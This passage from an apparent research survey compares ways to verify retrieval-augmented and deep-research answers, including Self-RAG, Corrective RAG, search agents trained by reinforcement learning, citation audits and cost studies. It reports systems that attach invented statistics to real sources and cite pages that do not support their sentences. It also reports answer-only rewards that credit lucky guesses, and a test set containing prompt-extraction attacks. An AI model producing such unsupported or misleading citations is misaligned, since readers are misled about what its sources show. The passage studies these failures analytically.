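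When Llama checked its own statements, the F1 score, which combines citation precision and recall, was 73.0, or 7.0 points lower than with the NLI verifier. In a separate test on all 948 questions, removing the verifier altogether lowered F1 by 8.8 points, from 77.7 to 68.9. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Llama's self-check was not much better than no check.

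The experiment does not show that self-preference was the reason, because DeepSeek-R1 is far stronger than Llama 3 8B and the NLI model was trained specifically to judge support. Isolating self-preference would require two equally capable verifiers, only one of which had written the answers.

In *ALIGNRAG*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a system that answers from retrieved passages, gets a written critique and then answers again. They compared a model's critique of its own answer with one from a specially trained Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows average scores on five question sets.

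| Model writing the answer | No critique | Its own critique | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 57.8 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 60.7 | 62.8 |

In the first row, the writer and the critic both began as Llama. Llama gained almost nothing from its own critique, but 2.9 points from the critique of a version of Llama trained as a critic. A checker may therefore not need to come from another model family if it is trained well. The critic's 10,000 training examples came from the same five question sets, which probably helped it here, though it also did better than self-critique on two sets it wasn't trained on.

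The models that wrote the answers in these experiments had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger models may be better at judging whether sources support what they wrote, but the results of Lu and colleagues are a reason to test this before relying on it.

### Agreement, confidence and unanswerable questions

Using two verifiers does not guarantee an independent check. In *Beyond Component Strength*, Krishnan (2025) tested a RAG system with only 57 documents, in which one of the two verifiers was the same model that wrote the answers. The 50 test queries included 15 ordinary factual questions, 10 legitimate questions about AI security, and 25 attacks, such as requests to reveal hidden instructions.

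The system could not answer the ten security questions from its documents and replied that it did not have enough information. It recorded these replies as "abstained" when it used one verifier but as "unsupported" when it used two, and the evaluation counted the unsupported replies as hallucinations. The hallucination rate on the 25 queries that were not attacks was therefore 40%, although the system had invented nothing in those ten replies. The average confidence with two verifiers was 0.988. Their agreement made the verdicts look reliable but did not show that the label was correct.

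Krishnan also reports that combining the two verifiers with web search and adjustable confidence thresholds cut refusals from 40% to 2%. The evidence for this is weak. The first figure covers only the 25 queries that were not attacks, while the second covers all 50. The combined system also had a recorded hallucination rate of 40%. If these hallucinations were again mislabelled refusals, the system was still declining to answer about as often as before. If not, it gave unsupported answers to 20 of the 50 queries.

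Other systems that check one claim at a time could make the same labelling mistake. For instance, a verifier could reject the accurate statement that the documents name no successor, because that statement does not appear in the passage about Rao. To avoid this, a system has to separate claims about the world from statements about gaps in the evidence, and check the latter against everything it retrieved.

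## Do search agents and deep research systems verify what they write?

A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for and when to stop. Unlike the fixed pipeline, it can look for a fact that its first search missed. Deep research systems use such agents to write long reports with citations to dozens of web pages. The extra searching can give a system more evidence to check its sentences against. But training usually does not reward search agents for this check, and audits of finished reports find many citations that do not support the sentences they are attached to.

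### How a search agent works

Mishra and colleagues describe a search agent as a loop. The model starts with a working memory that holds only the user's question. At each step it can send a query to the retriever, write down an intermediate conclusion, use another tool or stop. The program adds the result to the memory, and the loop continues until the model stops or reaches a limit. The model then writes its answer from the memory.

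Suppose a user asks who runs the bank, and the first search finds only the passage about Rao. A search agent can write "Rao left in 2015, so I need the successor", search for appointments made that year and find Okafor.

This note serves some of the same purposes as Self-RAG's reflection tokens, but in ordinary words. Self-RAG's program can use the probability of a support label to rank or remove a sentence. A remark in free text has no fixed form that a program could use this way, and the model may not write one at all. Mishra and colleagues list four properties that a system needs to count as agentic: a repeated loop of decisions, queries written along the way, retrieval as a tool and a lasting memory. A system can have all four without comparing its answer with the evidence.

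### Training on the final answer

Self-RAG learned from labelled examples. According to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), such methods often depend on high-quality demonstrations, which are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. The model tries each question, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

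Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained a search agent this way. Their prompt tells the model to reason first, then either search or answer, and to put each part between its own pair of markers. When the model completes a query, the program pauses it, runs the search and inserts the results. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

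Here x is the question and y is the whole attempt, including the reasoning, queries and search results. The reward r is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the model π_θ for moving too far from a reference model π_ref. As in Self-RAG, the training loss excludes the words of the retrieved passages.

In one of the two training methods that Jin and colleagues used, the model attempts each question several times. If two of five attempts are right, the average reward is 0.4. Training then makes the two right attempts more likely, because they scored above average, and the three wrong ones less likely. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so training also reinforces any pointless search that came before a right answer.

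Jin and colleagues report that, on seven question sets, the method raised accuracy by an average of 41% with a model of 7 billion parameters and 20% with one of 3 billion, compared with RAG systems that used the same retriever. These are relative gains, so a rise from 30% to 42% correct would count as 40%.

The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. One attempt might find a page on Okafor's appointment. Another might find nothing useful and supply the name from the model's parameters. A third might misread a page about a different bank and get the name right by luck. All three get a reward of 1. The prompt also asks for the answer without a detailed explanation, so there are no supporting sentences or citations to reward. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar agent that learned without any labelled reasoning steps.

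Rewarding only the answer could still teach a model to check its work, because checking sometimes corrects a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues point to earlier models that learned to verify and correct themselves in this way. But a check increases the reward only if it changes the final answer. If the model already has the right name, finding a page that confirms it does not increase the reward.

### Repairing the search path

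A poor query early on can mislead every later step. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-R2*, give an example in which an agent fixes on Aguinaldo when the question is about Quezon, and its later searches follow the wrong man. Their system tries to repair such an attempt without discarding all of it:

1. The model searches, reasons and drafts an answer.
2. A component called the discriminator estimates the probability that the whole attempt is coherent, and accepts it if the probability reaches a threshold.
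3. If not, a second component, the trimmer, picks the step where the attempt first went wrong.
4. The system keeps everything before that step, and the model continues afresh from there.

The cycle repeats up to a fixed number of times. After the last repair, the published procedure returns the new version without running the discriminator on it. The writer, discriminator and trimmer are the same language model with different prompts, so this is a form of self-checking.

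Search-R2 has a more detailed reward than Search-R1:

$$R(y) = r_{\text{outcome}} \times \left(1 + r_{\text{process}}\right)$$

The first term is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second, which counts only when the answer is right, is the share of retrieved passages that a separate judge considers useful. A right answer with four useful passages out of five scores 1.8, a correct guess with no useful passages scores 1, and a wrong answer scores 0 however good the search was.

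This rewards the agent more for finding evidence than for guessing. Across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, He, Hu and colleagues report consistent gains over ordinary RAG and over other agents trained by reinforcement learning. But the judge rates whether a passage is useful, and no step checks the answer's sentences against that passage. An agent that retrieved the passage about Rao and then misread it could still get credit for the passage if its final answer matched the reference.

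### Answering without opening a source

A search agent can also stop too early. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave agents one tool that returned five search results as short snippets and another that opened a result in full. An agent that answered from a snippet about Rao's appointment could miss Rao's departure, even though it could have opened the full passage in one more step.

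Roh and Han recorded 12,000 runs with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini on three sets of questions that require several facts. They also tested READ-GATE, a rule under which the program rejects any answer the agent gives before opening a passage and tells it to read one. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, on 1,000 questions per set. In the last column, the program itself added the text of the top result when the agent tried to answer without reading.

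| Question set | Wrong, with nothing opened | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.3% | 79.6% | 82.8% | 79.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 15.4% | 64.4% | 69.7% | 57.0% |
| MuSiQue | 51.5% | 34.2% | 43.6% | 38.1% |

On MuSiQue, the agent answered more than half of all questions wrongly without opening a passage. The rule helped on all three sets, while adding the text automatically helped less or did harm. Roh and Han suggest that choosing to read makes the model use the text better, but do not regard this as proven.

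The rule helped only an agent that skipped its reading. With GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning, accuracy on 100 questions per set did not change on HotpotQA and fell by 7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 4 on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the forced reading used up the agent's limited steps and left it without a complete answer to some questions it had previously got right.

However, more reasoning can also lead a model to open fewer sources, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when Roh and Han let it think for up to 1,024 tokens. The share of questions it answered without opening anything rose by 5.7, 24.8 and 42.6 percentage points on the three sets, and it lost 44 to 73 correct answers per 1,000 questions. All three models are small or inexpensive, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones.

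Opening a passage is also only a first step in checking an answer. In runs where the agent read something both with and without the rule, the rule made no measurable difference to errors made after the agent had read the right evidence.

### Do the citations in research reports hold up?

For *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (August 2025) sent 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. The set included 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A program split each answer into statements, and GPT-5 judged whether each listed source supported each statement.

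The table covers five deep research systems and GPT-5's ordinary web search. An unsupported statement is relevant to the question, but no listed source supports it. Citation accuracy, which is the same as citation precision, is the share of citations that support their statement.

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
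| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5 did far better with deep research than with an ordinary web search, so long reports need not be poorly supported. The highest figures need caution because Perplexity's sources apparently supported almost none of its relevant statements, yet more than half of its citations were accurate. Both could be true if the accurate citations mostly followed statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant, which only the first measure excludes.

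The judge was also imperfect. Its verdicts on support had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels in a sample of 100. The program could not read about 15% of the linked pages, so a statement supported only by one of those pages could count as unsupported. Elsewhere in the paper, Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is a later audit of 14 newer models, which searched the web and wrote reports with links. It tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether the page supported the sentence that cited it. The paper calls the last test a "fact check", but it doesn't check whether the sentence is true. The table shows results for six of the models.

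| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The other closed models (Codex, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash) had support rates between 45.2% and 68.9%. Three open models (OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large) produced a cited report for at most 40% of queries. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

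A reader who clicks a link in one of these reports will therefore nearly always reach a working page on the right subject, which makes the remaining errors hard to notice. For example, a page about the bank's history would pass the first two tests as a source for "Rao has run the bank since 2010", even if it gave the date Rao left.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 had already fallen to 45.9% at a limit of 10. The share of relevant pages stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts when they have to combine many sources.

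The details of the method could affect these numbers. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that had no citation, though the citation may not have been for all of them. Another model judged whether the cited sources supported the sentences, after the researchers had adjusted it using 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The paper describes 130 queries, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only about 30.

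### Where the errors enter

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. Each agent works mostly from what the previous one passed on, so a mistake can pass through several agents and into the report.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such mistakes in Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which in May 2026 were the top three open-source systems on the leaderboard of DeepResearch Bench, a collection of research tasks. The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and sorted the errors into four types. The examples here use the bank.

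| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes say that Rao left in 2015, and the report says that Rao still runs the bank. |
| Reliance on uncited input | The notes name Okafor without a source, and the report repeats the name. |
| Missing citation | The notes cite a page for Okafor's appointment, and the report leaves the citation out. |
| Insufficient citations | A sentence combines facts from two pages and cites only one. |

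Across 20 tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. To trace an unsupported sentence, a program first tested whether the agent that wrote the report had handled its material correctly. If so, the program tested the agent that had supplied the material, and so on back towards the original pages.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports were traced to the orchestrator, although it made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher. The tracing method may partly explain this, because it works backward from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invented a date and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the error would be attributed to the orchestrator alone.

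The systems made different kinds of errors. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. MS-Agent, which uses three sizes of GPT-5, sometimes cited its internal notes instead of web pages. Agents that summarised a single document made the fewest mistakes.

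Based on these findings, Hirsch and colleagues tested two small changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the original pages. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to almost 70%, and the extracts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so that gain is uncertain. The automatic labels also matched human labels for only 76% of 50 sentences.

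### Revising a report

A user who finds a mistake can ask the system to correct it, but the correction may damage other parts of the report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, ACL 2026) tested five deep research agents for this problem: OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research with GPT-4.1 models, Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu.

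Each agent wrote a report and then received simulated feedback. Some feedback asked for missing content, some asked for a change of format, and some only told the agent to reflect on its report and revise it. The agents usually made more than 90% of the requested changes. But after feedback about content, an average of 31% of the points covered in the first report became less complete or disappeared. After feedback about format, which should not affect content, 21% did.

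The instruction to reflect, which is the closest to self-checking, lowered the share of cited claims that were supported by their sources. This happened for all four agents that produced citations, on all three sets of questions. The share fell by 2.4 to 10.3 points for three of the agents. It fell by 55.6 to 67.4 points for Sonar, largely because 68% of Sonar's revised reports contained no citations.

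A separate model that made only the requested edits did less damage to the content, reducing the share of damaged points from 29.6% to 10.7% for OpenAI's agent. But support for cited claims fell by 30.4 points, compared with 22.2 when the agent revised the report itself. Over several rounds, agents also undid earlier corrections. By the fourth version, Sonar's reports satisfied only 66% of the requests made so far.

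OpenAI has since released much stronger models than the ones in this test. Chen, Li and colleagues ran only a small experiment with a larger model, o3, and say the effect of model size is still unclear.

### Missing and one-sided evidence

A report can also mislead through what it leaves out. A check of its sentences cannot detect this, because there is no sentence to check. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, built a test of such gaps from Wikipedia. They turned links between articles into 44,102 points that a report might cover, spread over 144 research tasks. Breadth measures how many major directions a report covers, and depth measures how far it follows each chain of related facts. The overall score for a task is the geometric mean

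$$S = \sqrt{\text{breadth} \times \text{depth}}$$

Of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, at 57.04%. Grok 4.5 scored 50.98%, o3 Deep Research 49.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol 47.80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.50%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since. The agents never saw the list of points, which had about 306 entries per task on average, and a good report could reasonably leave many of them out, so these scores do not mean that the rest of each report was wrong.

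Omissions are more serious when they all favour one side, which can happen even when every citation in an answer is accurate. Many debate questions in DeepTRACE, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", leaned towards one answer. Between 54.7% and 94.8% of the deep research systems' answers to these questions did not include arguments from both sides.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, studied how an agent that first finds a supporting document may search for more of the same and stop before it finds any opposing evidence. They scored each document from −1 to 1 for which way it pointed and how strongly, then compared the average score of the documents an agent had read with the average for all available documents.

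In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B searched 3,169 studies to answer 200 medical questions. The available studies stayed the same, but the search results listed either supporting or opposing studies first. Changing the order moved the average of the studies read by 0.24. In a test on 36 debate topics, Open Deep Research, a public agent, made four searches per run. The order moved the average of the first two documents it selected by 0.58.

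Xiao and colleagues propose a correction that gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose. Before stabilising the result, their method computes

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m} + \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\, p_t\, s_t}$$

Here N is the number of available documents, K is the maximum number of steps and T is the number the agent took. A model predicts a score for every document in advance, and m̄ is the average prediction. At step t the agent opens a document with true score Y_t and predicted score m_t. The agent chooses that document with probability p_t, and the search lasts until that step with probability s_t.

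Suppose two of four documents score 1 and the other two score −1, so the true average is 0. The agent opens one document, and because of the ranking, it chooses each supporting document with probability 0.4 and each opposing one with probability 0.1. If all the predictions are 0, the estimate is 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 after a supporting document and −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5 after an opposing one. The expected estimate is 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which matches the true average. The expected raw score of the opened document is 0.6.

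The example also shows a weakness, because the estimate of −2.5 lies far outside the scale. The final method, CESS, therefore pulls each estimate towards the predicted average and keeps it between −1 and 1. The table shows the average distance from the true value, again counting only the first two documents for the debate topics.

| Estimate | Medical questions | Debate topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.573 |
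| Predictions alone, ignoring the search | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.229 |

CESS was the most accurate in both tests. On the debate topics, though, predicting every document's score without looking at the search did almost as well, so most of the improvement there came from the predictions. CESS also needs a complete list of available documents and a record of how likely the agent was to choose each one. Xiao and colleagues had both because they controlled the search tool, but nobody has such a list for the open web.

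A system searching the open web can also cite quite different sources when given the same request again. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, but two typical reports shared only about two. The study used a single prompt, and different pages may support the same facts. Still, a careful audit of one report may reveal little about the sources behind the next.

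### From the citation to the reliability of the source

None of these audits checks whether a claim's source is reliable. Onweller and colleagues, Venkit and colleagues, and Hirsch and colleagues stop checking once they find that a page supports the sentence, so they would accept the outdated 2012 news story about Rao. DRBench Pro looks for missing content. Xiao and colleagues gave every document equal weight, although their method allows better studies to count for more.

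A fuller audit would also have to check when a source was published, whether its claim was well supported and whether better sources disagreed. Combining the existing tests would not check all of this, because a report could cite its sources accurately, cover every major topic and still rely on a retracted study.

Such an audit would need records that developers often do not publish. Hirsch and colleagues could trace errors between agents because they had a log of what each agent received. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. They found that developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

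## How do the approaches compare on the same task, and what does each cost?

A fair comparison gives each method the same language model, questions and documents. Few published tests do this, and the ones that come closest leave out draft repair. Their results suggest that on short factual questions, a newer model with a plain prompt does about as well as Self-RAG or better, although Self-RAG training can still improve citations. Repeated checking can cost almost 30 times as much as plain RAG.

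### The methods set against the six checks

In the table, "yes" means the published procedure requires the check, and "optional" means the model may skip it. "Draft repair" refers to RARR and similar systems.

| | Plain RAG | Self-RAG | Corrective RAG | Draft repair | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Relevance | ranking only | yes | yes | ranking only | optional |
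| Sufficiency | no | no | no | no | optional |
| Support | no | yes | no | yes | optional |
| Citation | no | yes | no | in some systems | optional |
| Source | no | no | favours Wikipedia | rarely | optional |
| Who judges | nobody | the generator | a small evaluator | a verifier or the generator | the agent |
| On failure | nothing | ranks the sentence lower | searches the web | edits, deletes or flags | may search again |
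| Special training | none | critic and generator | evaluator | often a verifier | often the agent |

Suppose each method has a passage saying that Rao was appointed in 2010 and left in 2015, but the generator writes "Rao has run the bank since 2010".

- Plain RAG would return the sentence, because no step compares it with the passage.
- Self-RAG should label it unsupported, but could still return it if no other candidate scores higher.
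- Corrective RAG would return it, because the evaluator sees only the passage, which is relevant.
- Draft repair should catch it and correct the dates.
- A search agent might avoid it by finding Okafor's appointment, but could also return it unchecked. In the loop that Mishra and colleagues define, the decision to stop leads straight to the final text.

### A comparison on one model from 2023

Yan and colleagues compared Self-RAG and Corrective RAG under nearly matched conditions. They used the 7-billion-parameter model that Asai and colleagues had trained for Self-RAG, along with the same search results, but copied Self-RAG's scores from the 2023 paper instead of running it again. The biography score estimates the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

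| System | PopQA | Biographies | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 52.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 53.2 |
| Self-RAG | 54.9 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Corrective RAG | 59.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Both together | 61.8 | 86.2 | 74.8 | 67.2 |

Corrective RAG beat Self-RAG by 4.9 points on PopQA, but Self-RAG won by 7.1 points on biographies. This fits what each method checks. A PopQA answer is one short fact, so getting it right depends mostly on finding the right passage, while a biography has many sentences that could each misstate a good passage. Corrective RAG's evaluator was also trained on other PopQA questions, which probably helped it on that test.

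Web access explains part of the gain from combining the two methods. When Yan and colleagues gave Self-RAG only the web results, its PopQA score rose from 54.9 to 57.9, a little under halfway to the combined method's 61.8.

Yan and colleagues also tried Self-RAG's procedure on the ordinary Llama 2 model, which had never learned the reflection tokens. It scored 29.0 on PopQA, compared with 50.5 for plain RAG, and 0.7 on PubHealth. Random guessing on PubHealth's true-or-false questions would score about 50, but the model scored near zero because it mostly failed to write "true" or "false", as Yan and colleagues confirm. The result shows that Self-RAG needs its special training, but not how well the model judged the evidence without it.

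The form of the answers may also have affected the scores in the table. Plain RAG's 39.0 on PubHealth is also below the 50 expected from random guessing. Self-RAG could not give an invalid answer on this test, because Asai and colleagues used a program that added up the scores for each option and chose the option with the highest total. Some of the 33-point gap between the two systems may therefore come from how they chose an answer.

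### Does a newer model with a plain prompt do as well?

*SKILL-RAG* (2025) compared the three methods on Llama 2 7B and on Qwen3 8B, an open model from 2025. The table shows simple averages over the paper's four question sets.

| System | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| Corrective RAG | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| Self-RAG | 55.9 | 57.1 |

Self-RAG's lead over plain RAG shrank from about two points to a little over one. Qwen3 with plain RAG scored almost the same as Llama 2 with Self-RAG, so using a newer model improved scores about as much as the extra training did. Self-RAG also beat Corrective RAG on all four datasets, whereas Yan and colleagues found Corrective RAG ahead on three of the four they used.

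*InstructRAG* (2024) compared Llama 3 8B Instruct retrained as a Self-RAG model with the original model given a plain prompt, and also measured citations. The researchers searched extensively for good settings for the Self-RAG training. The last three columns show results on ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions.

| Model and method | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Expected answers included | Citation precision | Citation recall |
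|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain prompt | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 40.0 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| 8B, retrained as Self-RAG | 55.8 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| 70B, plain prompt | 63.8 | 76.3 | 60.2 | 43.1 | 62.9 | 67.6 |
| 8B, prompt with worked explanations | 64.2 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 44.7 | 70.9 | 74.1 |

The plain prompt matched or beat Self-RAG on every measure of correctness, and led by 14 points on Natural Questions. Self-RAG had better citations. A model almost nine times as large answered more questions correctly, but its citation precision was less than a point higher.

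The last row shows the paper's proposed method, which needs no training. Its prompt includes examples that explain how the passages lead to the answer. Reflection tokens can improve this model's citations, but this prompting method did better than the Self-RAG version on every measure, including citations.

*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* more recently tested the original Self-RAG 7B on completing facts, such as who founded a given company. On 1,500 facts from WikiData5M, Self-RAG got 52.1% exactly right. RC-RAG, which searches with several wordings of each relation, got 59.1% with Llama 2 7B as the generator. Both scored 60.8% on common facts, but Self-RAG fell to 43.0% on rare ones and RC-RAG only to 52.8%.

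RC-RAG had advantages that Self-RAG lacked. It combined keyword and vector search, and GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than Llama 2, summarised the passages before Llama 2 processed them. The alternative wordings seem to explain only a little of RC-RAG's lead. In a version that used Mistral 7B as the generator, removing them from every stage lowered the score by 3.6 points to 61.2%, still well above Self-RAG's.

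None of these tests used a frontier model of 2026. Training a model to write reflection tokens requires access to its parameters, so outside researchers can only imitate Self-RAG on most commercial models. Onweller and colleagues did audit research reports from closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the cited pages supported between 39% and 77% of the sentences. Strong models answer short questions well without these methods, but their longer texts still need to be checked against the sources they cite.

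### Does it pay to decide when to search?

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, tested 35 ways of deciding when to search, all with Llama 3.1 8B and the same keyword retriever. They did not include Self-RAG or Corrective RAG. They used 500 questions from each of six datasets and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

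The table averages their results for some of the methods. IRCoT searches after each step of reasoning. Adaptive-RAG, by Jeong and colleagues, matches the number of searches to the complexity of the question. DRAGIN triggers searches much as FLARE does, but ignores low probabilities for common words. Under the entropy rule, the model first answers without documents, and the system runs one search if the average uncertainty of the words in that answer is high.

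| Method | Accuracy, one fact needed | Accuracy, several facts needed | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9% | 23.7% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3% | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Entropy rule | 48.7% | 29.6% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0% | 33.6% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| IRCoT | 45.1% | 34.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| FLARE | 44.5% | 29.5% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
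| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 34.0% | 5.0 | 2.5 |

On questions that need one fact, the methods that can search repeatedly beat a single automatic search by at most one point, and some did worse. Three of them gained four to five points on questions that need several facts. Their advantage probably comes more from the extra searches than from good decisions about when to search. DRAGIN, for example, was poor at identifying which questions the model could answer by itself.

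A search agent lets the language model decide whether to search. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that had one search tool with a fixed pipeline. The pipeline used a router, a small program that compares the question with examples to determine whether a search is needed. Half of the test questions called for a search. The agent did slightly better than the router on questions about finance and English grammar.

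The agent did much worse on FEVER, where the system has to verify a user's statement against Wikipedia. The router searched for 84.4% of the statements that needed it, and the agent for only 49.3%. The agent was skipping necessary searches, and few of the searches it did make were unnecessary. Its F1 of 64.6 with a recall of 49.3 means that about 94% of them were justified. This contradicts the explanation given by Ferrazzi and colleagues, who attribute the low figure to the agent often searching when it should not have.

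Searching again did not help much either. The agent searched again about 10% of the time, and on average 53% of the documents it then retrieved were ones it already had. The pipeline's reranker put relevant documents near the top more reliably than the agent did.

### Running time, tokens and price

Yan and colleagues measured the average time per PopQA question and estimated the computation each method needs.

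| System | Seconds per question | Computation relative to plain RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0.36 | 1 |
| Corrective RAG | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Self-RAG | 0.74 | 1 to 5 |
| Both together | 0.91 | 1.03 to 3 |

Self-RAG's computation varies widely because it may answer without a search or process several passages separately. The combined system's maximum is lower because it receives only three blocks of text. The figures cover only generation, not retrieval or data processing, so a user of Corrective RAG would also wait for the web search and for ChatGPT to write the query.

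Methods that critique an answer over several rounds cost far more. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková, 2026) compared two of them, MetaRAG and SIM-RAG, with plain RAG on 500 HotpotQA questions, using GPT-3.5. MetaRAG compares its answer with one from a smaller model. If the two differ too much, it checks for gaps in the evidence and faults in the reasoning, then searches again or revises the answer. SIM-RAG uses a small trained critic to decide when the system has enough evidence to stop.

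| System | Exactly right, out of 500 | Model requests per question | Tokens per question | Price for 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 154 | 1.0 | 870 | $1.30 |
| SIM-RAG | 211 | 6.5 | 14,118 | $21.30 |
| MetaRAG | 171 | 14.9 | 30,065 | $37.66 |

The paper labels the token counts as averages per request, but they are probably per question, because this version of GPT-3.5 accepts only about 16,000 tokens at a time and the prices match a per-question count. MetaRAG answered 17 more questions correctly than plain RAG for an extra $36, or about $2 per additional correct answer. SIM-RAG's 57 additional correct answers cost about 35 cents each. GPT-3.5 is an old model and current prices differ, but the cost ratios between methods depend mainly on the number of tokens.

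More checking did not always improve MetaRAG's answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková changed the threshold that triggers a critique. At the original setting of 0.4, MetaRAG averaged 4.2 rounds of reasoning per question and 33.4% exact matches. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 cut the rounds to 2.5 and raised exact matches to 38.1%.

SIM-RAG's critic used fewer resources but depended on the retriever it had been trained with. Adding a reranker to a version that used Llama 3.3 70B lowered its HotpotQA score from 43.1% to 21.4%. MetaRAG, which uses prompts to critique its answers, improved slightly with the same change. A company that trains a critic may have to retrain it whenever the company changes its search system.

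Ferrazzi and colleagues found that their search agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the fixed pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long to run. *AgenticRAG* (2026) evaluates an agent designed to search company documents. On BRIGHT, a test where finding the right document takes some reasoning, the agent used 52,300 tokens per question, compared with 20,400 for a single search. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranked a correct document first far more often (49.6% recall, up from 8.4%). On questions about long financial filings, it used 114,800 tokens, 7.8 times as many as a single search, and answered 92% correctly. Systems that were given the right evidence, without having to search for it, answered 94% correctly.

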